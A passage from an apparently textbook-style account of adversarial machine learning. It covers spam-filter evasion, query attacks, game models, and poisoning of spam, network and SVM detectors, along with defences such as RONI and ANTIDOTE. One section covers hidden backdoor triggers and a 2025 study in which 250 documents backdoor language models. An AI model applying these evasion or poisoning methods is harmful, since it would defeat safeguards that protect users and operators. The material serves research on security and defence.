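Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common, so the first term is zero. A message contains "refinance", which is 10 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, and "click", which is 11 times as common. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 2.3 and 2.4, so the score is 4.7. If the filter blocks everything above 1.7, this message is 3.0 above the threshold.

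The spammer now adds words that are more common in legitimate mail. A word that occurs in 5% of legitimate messages and 3% of spam lowers the score by about 0.5. Six such words bring it down to 1.7, and the filter lets the message through. The sales pitch stays the same, and the extra words can go at the bottom, where no customer will read them. John Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, traced the weakness to the naive assumption, which makes a filter accept an innocent word wherever it appears.

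### Finding innocent words

The spammer has to know which words the filter counts as innocent. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) reviewed a year of attempts to get past filters and found that most had failed. Adding random dictionary words made little difference because they were about as likely to occur in spam as in legitimate mail. Misspelling words made a message look more like spam. In Graham's filter, "Viagra" had a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" one of 0.9998 (4.2 and 8.5 in log-odds). The gap would be smaller for most people, because Graham received a lot of legitimate mail about spam. He thought only a rewrite in less suspicious language was likely to work, and that software could not do this for spammers because "it would take AI". Language models can now do this cheaply, so the difficulty of rewriting no longer protects filters.

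Graham had also argued that spammers could not discover the most innocent words, because these differ for each recipient and include the names of friends and terms from work. Graham-Cumming, who wrote the filter POPFile, tested this at a 2004 spam conference at MIT, as he describes in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006). First he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. Then he added a web bug, a remote image that shows the sender when a recipient opens the message. Whenever a message got through, he used its random words to train a second Bayesian filter. After 10,000 messages to one user, he had a small set of words that could get spam past the first filter.

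Graham-Cumming considered this attack impractical, and a user can defeat it by switching off remote images. But Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, pointed out that it might be worth the effort against a large group of people sharing one filter. An attacker could also find useful words without feedback. When Graham-Cumming collected uncommon words that appeared near his email address online, about 40% were "pure ham", meaning that his filter associated them only with legitimate mail.

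Adding common English words to spam often got it past some filters. Wittel and Wu took a short advertisement for anti-spyware software and made 1,000 versions of it, each with 100 common words added. The filter SpamBayes labelled 943 of them legitimate and the other 57 unsure. CRM114, a filter that also looks at patterns of several words, caught all 1,000. Graham-Cumming notes the criticism that the test messages had very little header information, which most real filters rely on heavily.

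### A game between filter and spammer

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described the contest as a game between two players with their own costs and rewards. Nature draws legitimate and malicious messages from fixed distributions. The spammer may then replace each malicious message x with an altered version A(x), and the filter C labels what arrives. The spammer cannot change legitimate mail. The two players try to maximise

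filter's utility = E[ U_C(C(A(x)), y) − cost of measuring features ]

spammer's utility = E[ U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x)) ]

Here y is the true class, U_C and U_A are what each player gains or loses from the filter's decision, and W is the cost of the alterations. Measuring features takes almost no resources in spam filtering, but the measurement term would matter in counter-terrorism, where gathering each fact may take many people and expensive equipment.

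In the experiments, the filter gains 1 for every correct decision and loses 1 for every spam message it lets through. It loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for blocking a legitimate message, because losing a real message is usually much worse than seeing an advertisement. These values determine the threshold for blocking. With a penalty of 10, blocking has the higher expected utility only when a message is more than (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5 times as likely to be spam as legitimate. The natural logarithm of 5.5 is about 1.7, the threshold in the earlier example.

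Dalvi and colleagues proved that such a game always has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone, if every alteration either reduces the spammer's utility by one unit or is impossible. But computing the equilibrium requires the exact probability of every possible message, and in more general versions of the game the number of strategies is extremely large. An equilibrium also assumes that the opponent plays perfectly. They therefore analysed single moves instead. The filter starts as ordinary naive Bayes, the spammer finds the best attack on it, and the filter adjusts to that attack.

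### The cheapest disguise

The spammer's best strategy is to find the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the score down to the threshold, which the paper calls the minimum cost camouflage. He uses it only if it costs less than he gains from delivery. In the experiments, he gains 20 per delivered message and each added word costs 1, so the six words in the example cost 6 and leave him with 14. If the message were 12 above the threshold, he would need 24 words, and he would do better to send the original and let the filter block it.

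A spammer who wants to add as few words as possible can start with those that lower the spam score most. The problem is harder when some words count more than others, as when he wants to add as few letters as possible. Suppose he needs to lower the score by 3.0 and has three words to choose from: "syntax", which lowers it by 2.0, and "vowel" and "tense", which lower it by 1.5 each. "Syntax" lowers the score most per letter, but it isn't enough on its own, and adding "vowel" brings the total to 11 letters. "Vowel" and "tense" together lower the score by exactly 3.0 with 10 letters.

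This is a form of the knapsack problem, in which someone with limited space has to choose the best combination of items. No known method always solves it quickly, but in practice it is still easy to solve. Dalvi and colleagues round the scores to small steps and calculate which changes are easiest for the spammer to make to close each smaller gap, first with one word available, then with two, and so on. Each answer builds on the previous ones, so the work grows only with the size of the gap and the number of possible changes.

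### Allowing for the disguise

The filter's designer can run the same calculation. When a message m arrives, it may be what the sender originally wrote, or it may be some other message in disguise. The adversary-aware filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into m:

P_A(m | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over every x for which A(x) = m

For example, suppose that spam and legitimate mail are again equally common, that an honest sender writes m with a probability of 2 in a billion, and that m occurs as an original spam message with a probability of 4 in a billion. The odds that m is spam are only 2 to 1, so plain naive Bayes lets it through. Now suppose there are also eight spam messages, each with a probability of 2 in a billion, that plain naive Bayes would block and whose easiest disguise is m. The probability that a spammer sends m is then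 4 + 8 × 2 = 20 in a billion, which raises the odds to 10 to 1, and the aware filter blocks m.

The full sum has far too many terms to compute, so the filter in the experiments used a lower bound that counts only the originals that differ from m in one feature. This worked well enough.

The formula can make the aware filter let blatant spam through. If plain naive Bayes would block a message and disguising it would have been worthwhile for the spammer, an optimal spammer would never send it unchanged. The sum for that message is therefore zero, and the aware filter accepts it. A spammer who changes nothing would do better against this filter than one who follows the optimal strategy. A mail provider could catch these messages by also running the plain filter, but it would then have the plain filter's false alarms as well.

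### Results on Ling-Spam

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The simulated spammer could add up to 20 words, add up to 200 characters, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms from WordNet, a database of English. With a false-positive penalty of 10, the filters missed the following numbers of spam messages:

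| Attack | Missed by naive Bayes | Missed by aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not reported |
| Added words | 481 | 93 |
| Added words, paid by the letter | 477 | 94 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Naive Bayes caught about four-fifths of the unaltered spam but none of it after the spammer added words. The adversary-aware filter restored the original performance and blocked no legitimate mail in either word-adding test. It helped less when the spammer replaced words with synonyms, still missing about a third of the spam.

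Average utility makes the result for naive Bayes look better than it was. A perfect filter would score 1. By the paper's counts, naive Bayes scored about 0.93 on unaltered mail and still scored 0.66 when it missed every spam message, because most of the mail was legitimate and it classified nearly all of that mail correctly.

The aware filter's results depend on strong assumptions. The spammer and the defender both know all the costs, and the spammer also knows the naive Bayes model exactly. He assumes the filter does not account for his attack, and the filter is designed on the assumption that he attacks optimally. The training data are clean, which rules out poisoning. In the main experiments, the simulated spammer also behaved exactly as the filter's model predicted, so the 93 misses reflect what a defender can achieve with perfect knowledge of the attack. A real defender would have to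 guess the costs, and according to the paper, those guesses would probably be rough.

A further experiment continued the game over repeated rounds. In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes model on the current filter's decisions, much as Graham-Cumming had trained his second filter, and attacked that model. The aware filter did better than naive Bayes in every round, but the game never settled, and the filter's utility alternated between two values. The spammer used the most innocent words so heavily that they became signs of spam, so he dropped them in the next round. Once they were rare in spam, they looked innocent again, and he went back to them. These abrupt changes in vocabulary violate one of Perdomo and colleagues' conditions for retraining to settle.

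### An attacker who can only send queries

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) thought it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the filter perfectly. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and he can send the filter any other message and see whether it passes. His ideal message is the one that would sell best, and every change to it has a cost. He succeeds if he finds a message that passes at a cost within a fixed factor of the lowest possible. The number of queries must grow only polynomially, for example with the square of the number of features, rather than doubling with each added feature. Unlike PAC learning, this task involves no distribution of inputs, and the attacker does not have to learn how the filter classifies most messages.

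Naive Bayes is a linear filter. If a linear filter's features are continuous quantities, the attacker can get as close to the lowest cost as he likes. He starts with the blocked message and changes one feature at a time to match the one that passes. When the verdict flips, he has two messages on opposite sides of the threshold that differ in a single feature. From there he increases or decreases each of the other features until the verdict flips again. The further he has to go, the smaller the feature's weight. Once he knows the weights, he changes only the feature with the most effect per unit of cost. Each extra feature adds only one more search, whereas each extra letter in a password multiplies an attacker's work.

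Real filters mostly record whether a word is present, which makes their weights harder for an attacker to measure. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so no fast method is known. The attacker can still find a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes, provided every change is equally bad for him. He starts with the legitimate message and reverses each difference from his ideal message that he can without getting blocked. Then he tries to replace two of the remaining differences with one, and repeats both steps until neither removes any more differences.

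The attacker ends up with at most twice as many changes as necessary because, if he has more, he can replace two of them with one. Suppose he has 12 changes and needs all of them, although a disguise with 5 different changes exists. Those 5 together close the gap to the threshold, so the best of them closes at least 1/5 of it. Any 11 of his own changes close less than the whole gap, so his two weakest together close less than 2/11 of it. Since 1/5 is more than 2/11, he can replace those two with the best of the 5 and still close the gap.

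Lowd and Meek tried this on filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, which users had labelled as spam or legitimate. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, a typical attack on naive Bayes took about 261,000 queries and found a disguise with 23 changes. With a list of the 1,000 most common words, it took about 25,000 queries and found one with 34 changes. No disguise in any test used more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes. However, in 16% of the runs against naive Bayes, the attacker never found a pair of messages to start from and would have had to try again with different messages.

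### Good words and better filters

Spammers usually want words that work for many messages. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how many words a spammer must add to get half of the blocked spam past a filter. They compared naive Bayes with a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up word weights but chooses them to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible.

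| Attack | Naive Bayes: words (queries) | Maximum entropy: words (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The attack without feedback used public collections, such as Reuters news articles, to choose words that are much more common in ordinary English than in spam. It worked because one filter served all users, so the attacker did not need to know any user's friends or profession.

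The maximum entropy filter let through 31% less spam than naive Bayes in ordinary tests, with both set to block 10% of legitimate mail. But an attacker who could send queries needed far fewer words to get spam past it than past naive Bayes, because it gave some words very large weights. A designer who compared only average errors would have chosen the filter that was easier to attack.

Whether the queries are worth sending depends on how many people the attacker can reach. In the paper's example, sending 100,000 test messages is reasonable if it gets 10 million advertisements past a filter, but even 10,000 would be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. Giving random wrong answers adds errors for ordinary users and does not protect the filter for long, since the attacker can repeat the queries and average the results.

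Lowd and Meek found only frequent retraining to be an effective defence. Attacks with the most effective good words reduced the amount of spam blocked by 87% for naive Bayes and by over 99% for maximum entropy. After retraining on 5,000 recent messages, including spam altered in the same way, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. But the retrained filters faced the same lists of words again, so the test did not show what would happen once spammers found new ones. Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, call retraining a weak solution because spammers adapt quickly and people have to label many new messages each time.

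### Training against the expected attack

In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) built the attack into training instead. To keep a classifier from giving too much weight to any single feature, they assumed that an adversary deletes features from the input and looked for the classifier that does best against the worst deletion. Their method used quadratic programming, which minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints, and they tried it on spam and handwritten digits.

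Suppose a filter blocks messages that score above 2, and a spam message contains five suspicious words. If one word has a weight of 5 and the others have none, the spammer only has to remove that word. If each has a weight of 1, the score is also 5, but he has to remove three. Both filters give the unaltered message the same score, so ordinary training doesn't favor the second, but training against deletions does. This is an early case of robust risk, where the allowed set contains versions of a message with some features missing. The set covers a misspelled "refinance", but not innocent words that a spammer adds.

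In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer model an attacker who has his own aims. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a move and the other sees it before responding. Here the learner commits to a filter, and the spammer takes it into account when he writes new mail. Brückner and Scheffer derive an optimisation problem whose solution is the best filter to commit to, and they test their approach on spam.

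Suppose one rule checks for suspicious words and misses 2% of past spam, while another checks the websites that messages link to and misses 5%. Changing the words costs the spammer 1 unit per message, changing the website costs 30, and a delivered message is worth 20. The word rule is better on past data, but once the spammer has responded, the word rule misses everything and the website rule still misses 5%, so the learner should commit to the website rule. In 2003, Graham had similarly advised filter writers to concentrate on links because spammers would find them the hardest part to change.

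In the Stackelberg model, the spammer has full information, which is pessimistic because mail providers do not publish their filters. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, studied the version in which each player moves without seeing the other's choice. They found conditions under which this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and methods for computing it. This partly answers a question that Dalvi and colleagues had left open, though for a different family of games.

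Li and Vorobeychik questioned how heavily earlier models penalized the attacker for changing a message. Most of these models counted replacing "money" with "cash" as two changes, although the swap hardly weakens the message. When such swaps carried only a small penalty, evasion was much easier in their experiments on mail from the energy company Enron. They also found that a filter using the number of words that gave the lowest error without an attack often used too few words to cope with one. Designers commonly drop words that add little accuracy, but a spammer can then replace a word the filter checks with a dropped synonym. One of Li and Vorobeychik's remedies was to treat each group of synonyms or near-spellings as a single feature.

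Their other remedy was a Stackelberg learner that trains a filter, runs a version of Lowd and Meek's query attack on it, adds the successful disguises to the problem, and trains again. To keep the computation manageable, they grouped the spammers and used 100 representative ones. Adversarial training of neural networks later used a similar loop.

### People who respond without malice

The same mathematics applies to people who are not attackers. In 2016 Moritz Hardt and three co-authors gave the name "strategic classification" to the problem of a decision-maker who publishes a rule and faces people who change their features to get a better result. A loan applicant may close unused credit cards because a bank's formula rewards it. Like the spammer, he weighs the gain from a change against the difficulty of making it. The designer has a new problem, however, because some changes are real improvements.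 Adding six innocent words doesn't stop a message from being spam, but an applicant who pays off his debts to raise his score becomes a safer borrower.

Performative prediction is more general still, because it does not assume that anyone calculates costs. It covers Dalvi and colleagues' game, but the game also specifies what the spammer can change and the cost of each change. A filter's designer can use those details to calculate which disguises to expect before any arrive.

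## Attacks on the training data

Spammers keep changing their mail, so operators keep retraining their spam filters. Retraining handles ordinary drift well, and Lowd and Meek found that it also restored their filters after a good-word attack. But a filter retrained on recent mail learns partly from messages that spammers wrote. A spammer can therefore send messages this week that cause the filter to misjudge other messages next week, instead of having to search for mistakes it already makes.

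### Three axes

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), by computer scientists at Berkeley, gave the first general account of such attacks. It sorted attacks on learning systems along three axes.

One way to classify attacks is by the attacker's influence. In a causative attack, the attacker changes the training data and so changes the model. In an exploratory attack, the attacker does not alter training but looks for weaknesses in the finished model, for example by sending it queries. Researchers now usually call causative attacks poisoning, and evasion is the main kind of exploratory attack.

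Another axis is the kind of harm. An integrity attack gets harmful input past the system. An availability attack causes so many errors, usually by blocking harmless input, that the system becomes useless. The last axis is how specific the attacker's goal is. A targeted attack focuses on one or a few inputs, while an indiscriminate attack can succeed with any input from a large class.

This gives eight classes of attack. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, illustrate them with a spam filter:

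| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Train the filter to pass one particular advertisement | Train the filter to block one particular message |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Train the filter to pass any one of several advertisements | Train the filter to block much of the user's legitimate mail |
| Exploratory, targeted | Disguise one particular advertisement | Flood one person's inbox with replies to spam that carries his address |
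| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Try many advertisements and send whichever passes | Flood any of several inboxes in the same way |

In a causative integrity attack, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" might first send "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?", which looks like harmless advice. If a filter that only checks which words occur trains on the advice as legitimate mail, it becomes more likely to pass the advertisement, because both messages contain the same words.

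Exploratory availability attacks on the learning part of a system were rare. Barreno and colleagues suspected that an attacker who can't influence training has easier ways to cause a denial of service.

The 2010 paper also describes these attacks as games. The defender chooses a learning algorithm, and the attacker then chooses how to influence the data. The games have separate distributions for training and use, whereas classical theory has one for both. In the exploratory game, the attacker controls only the distribution of inputs that the finished model receives. In the causative game, the attacker also influences the distribution of training data, so neither of the assumptions behind the PAC proof has to hold.

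Poisoned examples can have correct labels. One version of Polygraph, a system for detecting computer worms, learned by finding features that all its samples of a worm shared. James Newsome, Brad Karp and Dawn Song showed in 2006 that a worm's author could include the same irrelevant features in every early copy. Polygraph would then require those features, much as the elimination algorithm for conjunctions keeps every requirement that all its positive examples meet. Later copies without the features would evade detection.

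### Moving a boundary step by step

Barreno and colleagues calculated how much data an attacker needs in a deliberately simple case. An outlier detector averages its training data and accepts any new point within a fixed distance R of the average. It then adds the accepted points to its training data and recomputes the average. The attacker wants it to accept a target point well outside the boundary. He submits points at the edge of the accepted region, on the side nearest the target, because the detector would reject the target itself and never train on it. Each of these points pulls the average, and with it the boundary, a little closer to the target.

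The thief who copies files with an employee's password is a one-dimensional example. The employee's average was 50 files a day and the alarm limit was 90, so R is 40. Suppose the average covers 100 days. If the thief copies 90 files on his first day, the average rises to 50.4 and the upper limit to 90.4, so he can copy slightly more the next day.

If the detector starts with N honest points, the attacker's nth point moves the average by R/(N + n). After M points, the average has moved by

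R × [1/(N + 1) + 1/(N + 2) + … + 1/(N + M)]

which is less than R × ln((N + M)/N). To move the average by D times the radius, he therefore needs

M ≥ N × (e^D − 1)

To copy 130 files without setting off an alarm, the thief has to raise the average by 40. D is then 1, and he needs at least 172 days. To copy 210 files, he has to raise the average by 120, so D is 3 and he needs at least 1,909 days, or more than five years.

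The attacker's effort grows exponentially with distance because the detector keeps all its old data, including his own earlier points, and these slow the average's movement. A detector that keeps only the last 100 days is much easier to move. In the same calculation with this shorter memory, the thief reaches 210 files in about 170 days. Yet an operator who wants the detector to adapt to an employee's new duties would prefer the shorter memory. Barreno and colleagues describe this tension in learning systems generally, where a learner that relies more on its data adapts better but is also easier to manipulate.

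An attacker can also save points by taking longer. If the detector starts with no data and retrains T times, he needs at least

((T − 1) / (T − D))^(T − 1)

points. To move the average by three radii, that is 27 points over four rounds of retraining but only 10 over ten rounds. However long he waits, he needs at least eight.

These bounds assume that the attacker knows the detector exactly and supplies all the data once the attack begins. In practice, honest data would keep arriving and pull the average back, so the bounds are conservative for this detector. They don't apply to more complicated detectors, which the group studied through experiments.

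### Poisoning SpamBayes

SpamBayes, one of the filters that Wittel and Wu had tested, had over 700,000 downloads. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked it in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* with messages that made it block legitimate mail. A user whose legitimate mail keeps disappearing may switch the filter off, and will then see all the spammer's advertisements. The attacker could write the text of his messages but had little control over their headers, and the filter always trained on the messages as spam, which was the correct label.

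SpamBayes gives each word a score from 0 (legitimate) to 1 (spam). Apart from a correction for words with little data, the score is

share of spam with the word / (share of spam with the word + share of legitimate mail with the word)

Suppose "turbine" occurs in 20 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 1 of 5,000 spam messages, which gives it a score of 0.05. After 101 attack messages that contain the word, it occurs in 102 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.83. The scores of common words change less. A word that occurs in 500 legitimate messages and 20 spam messages goes from 0.04 to 0.19 if the same attack messages contain it.

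An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail can include an entire dictionary in each message. Nelson and colleagues tested this "dictionary attack" on samples of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on Enron's mail. When the attacker supplied 1% of the training messages, each containing 90,000 common words from Usenet discussion groups, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. A standard English dictionary did less damage because it lacked slang and common misspellings.

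The figure of 1% makes the attack look smaller than it was, as the paper points out. With 204 attack messages, about 2% of the total, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, so the attacker had written about 86% of the text.

The basic idea goes back to at least 2004. Graham-Cumming describes a report from that year by Stern, Mason and Shepherd of Dalhousie University, who lowered a filter's precision by adding common English words to spam. Spammers may have tried something similar. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) reproduces real emails full of rare words that look like dictionary attacks, though their senders may have had other reasons for writing them.

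A "focused attack" targets a single message. For example, a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid may send the customer spam containing words he expects in the bid, such as the competitor's name and products. Nelson and colleagues simulated this with 300 attack messages and an inbox of 5,000. Even when the attacker could guess only 30% of the words in the target message, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. They used only 20 targets, so the percentage is rough.

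They also tried two defences. One, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), trains a small filter with and without each new message, and discards the message if it causes too many extra errors on a set of test messages. In a small trial, RONI caught every dictionary-attack message and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. But it couldn't distinguish focused-attack messages from ordinary spam, because the bid that the attack was meant to block had not arrived yet and so was not in the test set.

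The other defence was to adjust the filter's thresholds after each retraining. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both legitimate mail and spam, so higher thresholds might still separate them. The adjustment kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but the filter then labelled almost all spam "unsure", so the user had to sort it.

### Poisoning a network detector

The group then turned to an integrity attack. In a denial-of-service attack, an attacker sends a target so much traffic that it stops working. Operators of large networks can detect these attacks with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. On Abilene, an American research network, four directions captured most of the variation in traffic across 54 links. A PCA detector treats variation along these directions as normal and raises an alarm when too much of the traffic falls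 outside them.

An attacker who plans to flood a network route can first add irregular extra traffic, called chaff, to it. PCA treats the directions of greatest variation in the traffic as normal, so enough chaff turns those directions towards the route. The later flood then looks more like normal traffic.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, poisoned one week of Abilene's traffic and measured how many simulated floods the detector missed the following week. It missed 4% without poisoning and 24% with chaff that increased traffic along the route by 10% on average. This attacker saw only the traffic where he entered the network. In *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), a second attacker could see every link and knew future traffic, which no real attacker could know. With 10% chaff, he raised the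 share of missed floods to 38%.

An attacker can also add chaff gradually, a method called the Boiling Frog. Each week, before retraining, the detector uses last week's model to discard any traffic it flags as abnormal. Because the attacker has already influenced that model, the detector accepts slightly more chaff each time. With increases of 5% a week, the attacker had a 50% chance of escaping detection after three weeks.

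The 2009 paper tested the slow attack on simulated traffic whose general pattern stayed the same from week to week. Abilene's real traffic had changed so much over six months that PCA didn't work consistently even without an attacker. An operator would therefore have trouble telling slow poisoning from ordinary drift.

ANTIDOTE, the defence that gave the paper its name, uses robust statistics. It replaces the standard deviation in PCA with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median. For example, traffic readings of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 have a standard deviation of 1.6 and a median absolute deviation of 1. If an attacker changes the 12 to 40, the standard deviation rises to 13.7, but the median absolute deviation stays at 1. ANTIDOTE also uses medians to set its alarm threshold. Rubinstein and colleagues found that it worked about as well as ordinary PCA on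 clean traffic and much better on poisoned traffic.

RONI needs a trustworthy set of test messages that resemble the ones under attack. ANTIDOTE does not, but like any method based on medians, it works only while most of the data are uncorrupted.

### Poisoning a support vector machine

A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Only the training examples close to the boundary, or on the wrong side of it, affect where it lies. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov studied how much damage a carefully chosen training example can do to such a classifier.

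"Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines" describes an attacker who knows the learning algorithm and the training data. The paper acknowledges that knowing the training data is generally unrealistic, but a real attacker could collect similar data. The attacker calculates how small changes to a poisoned example would affect the classifier's error on separate examples, makes the change that increases the error most, and repeats. This uses gradients to increase the loss in small steps, the reverse of how a designer uses them in training.

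In experiments on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, one poisoned image in a training set of about 100 raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The experiments show that a careful attacker can do far more damage than random mislabelling would with the same number of examples. A single image has less influence in a larger training set, so this result may not extend to a classifier trained on the full 60,000 images.

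### Hidden triggers

Operators have a fair chance of noticing a dictionary attack, because it causes many errors on ordinary mail. But an attacker who wants only one particular mistake can leave ordinary performance almost unchanged. In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the model to misbehave whenever an input contains a trigger, such as a rare phrase, and to behave normally otherwise.

Suppose a model errs on 1% of ordinary inputs and on every input with the trigger, and that the trigger occurs by chance in one input in a billion. Its average error is

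0.999999999 × 1% + 0.000000001 × 100% ≈ 1.0000001%

Random tests will almost certainly miss the trigger phrase because it is so rare. The backdoored model therefore scores practically the same as a clean one, but it fails every time the attacker uses the phrase.

Empirical risk minimisation doesn't remove a backdoor. The poisoned examples are part of the training set, so a model that fits both the poisoned and the clean examples has a lower training loss than one that fits only the clean examples.

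Barreno and colleagues suggested checking for causative attacks with a test set of known intrusions and variations on them. This can reveal that a retrained detector has stopped recognising an old attack, but it won't reveal a trigger that the defender hasn't thought of.

### Poisoning language models

Large language models learn from more text than their developers can read, much of it from public websites where anyone can write. The theory of malicious noise measures an attacker's power by the share of the training data that he controls, and it once seemed natural to do the same for language models. By this measure, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

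In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported an experiment that contradicted this. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set in which a trigger phrase preceded meaningless text. A successful attack made the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input. One hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text.

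SpamBayes provides a simple analogy for why the number of attack examples can matter more than their share of the training data. If a word never occurs in legitimate mail, no honest example offsets the attacker's. The word's score is then set by the correction for words with little data, which depends only on how many messages contain the word. With typical settings, ten attack messages raise the score of such a word from 0.5 to about 0.95, whether the filter trains on 10,000 other messages or 10 million. In the outlier detector, by contrast, every honest point counteracts the attack, so the effort required grows in proportion to the honest data. A rare trigger phrase is like the unused word in that few honest examples, if any, offset the attacker's. But a neural network doesn't count words as SpamBayes does, so this is at best part of the explanation.

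The result doesn't contradict the theorem on malicious noise, which concerns average error, because a backdoor barely changes the average.

The experiment has important limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that does little harm, and the same number of documents may not be enough for something more complicated, such as writing insecure code on command. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show that 250 documents would also work on much larger ones. The researchers also placed the documents in the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker has to get them past the developer's selection and filtering. Further training might then weaken the backdoor before the model's release. Even so, defenders can't rule out an attack of this kind just by keeping poisoned documents to a tiny share of the data.

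### A field gets its name

Researchers working on spam, intrusion detection and learning theory had few places to meet before 2007. That December, Richard Lippmann and Pavel Laskov organised a workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They later edited the 2010 issue of the journal *Machine Learning* in which Barreno and colleagues published the longer version of their taxonomy. AISec, an annual workshop on artificial intelligence and security, began in 2008 alongside a large computer security conference.

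The field had no settled name at first. Dalvi and colleagues wrote of "adversarial classification", Lowd and Meek of "adversarial learning", and the Berkeley group of "secure learning". The usual name came from *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a paper that Ling Huang, Anthony Joseph, Blaine Nelson, Benjamin Rubinstein and Doug Tygar published at AISec in 2011. The paper added privacy to integrity and availability as a third kind of harm, because an attacker may want to extract confidential training data from a model instead of causing errors. In September 2012 several researchers in the field led a week-long workshop on machine learning and computer security at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science.

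NIST's 2025 taxonomy still largely follows the Berkeley scheme and lists loss of availability, integrity and privacy among the attacker's goals. For generative AI, it adds a fourth goal, getting a model to help with something its developer has forbidden. It also treats backdoors as a separate kind of poisoning, whereas the 2006 scheme would have classed them as causative integrity attacks.

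## Training against the worst allowed input

Spam filters and intrusion detectors have opponents, so their designers had a reason to study attacks. Most other machine learning researchers had no such reason until 2013, when a change too small for a person to see was found to alter an image classifier's answer. By 2017 some researchers were training neural networks to minimise robust risk instead of average error. Their method uses gradients to attack the model as well as to adjust it, whereas ordinary training uses them only to adjust it.

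### Following the gradient

Lowd and Meek's query attack worked on linear filters, and other evasion attacks of the time were also limited to fairly simple classifiers. Biggio, Corona and colleagues removed this limit in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which they presented in 2013 and put online in 2017. They assumed that the classifier computes a score g(x) and flags the input x as malicious if the score is above a threshold. They also assumed that the attacker can calculate the score's gradient, which lists how fast the score changes as each feature changes.

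The attacker starts with a malicious input x₀ and looks for the input with the lowest score within a distance d_max of it. He moves the input a short step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. If the step takes it beyond d_max, he moves it back to the edge of the permitted region (a projection). He repeats this until further steps barely lower the score. He continues even after the input gets past the threshold, because a slightly stricter threshold would catch an input that only just passed.

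The paper first tries this on a classifier trained on 100 images to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The attack could change the grey levels of a 3 by 5,000 in total, the equivalent of turning about 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white. The classifier then read the 3 as a 7, although the altered image only weakly resembled one.

A more realistic test used PDF files, a common carrier of malicious code. The detectors counted keywords that describe the objects in a file. Removing an object can corrupt a PDF, but adding one is easy, so the allowed set contained only files with extra keywords. With the threshold set to flag 0.5% of legitimate files, a linear support vector machine missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. In most cases the attack repeatedly added the same keyword, /Linearized, because that keyword had the largest weight.

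In a second version of the test, the attacker collected 100 files, used the detector to label them, trained his own classifier on the labels, and attacked that classifier instead of the detector. The resulting files got past the real detector almost as often.

Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, but only because the attack's search stopped too early. The network in the paper turned a total h into a score between 0 and 1 by the formula g = 1/(1 + e^(−h)), whose slope is g(1 − g). At h = 0 the slope is 0.25, but at h = 10 it is about 0.000045, some 5,500 times smaller. When the network flags a file with great confidence, a small step hardly changes the score, so the attack stops. Biggio and colleagues added a second term that pulls the file towards regions where legitimate files are common, much as mimicry attacks do with system calls. With that term, the attack could evade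 the networks as well. Many later defences also seemed secure only because the search for an attack stopped too early.

*Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks using PDF files, credits these experiments with the first evidence that non-linear malware detectors can fail in this way, although earlier work had reported the opposite.

### Changes nobody can see

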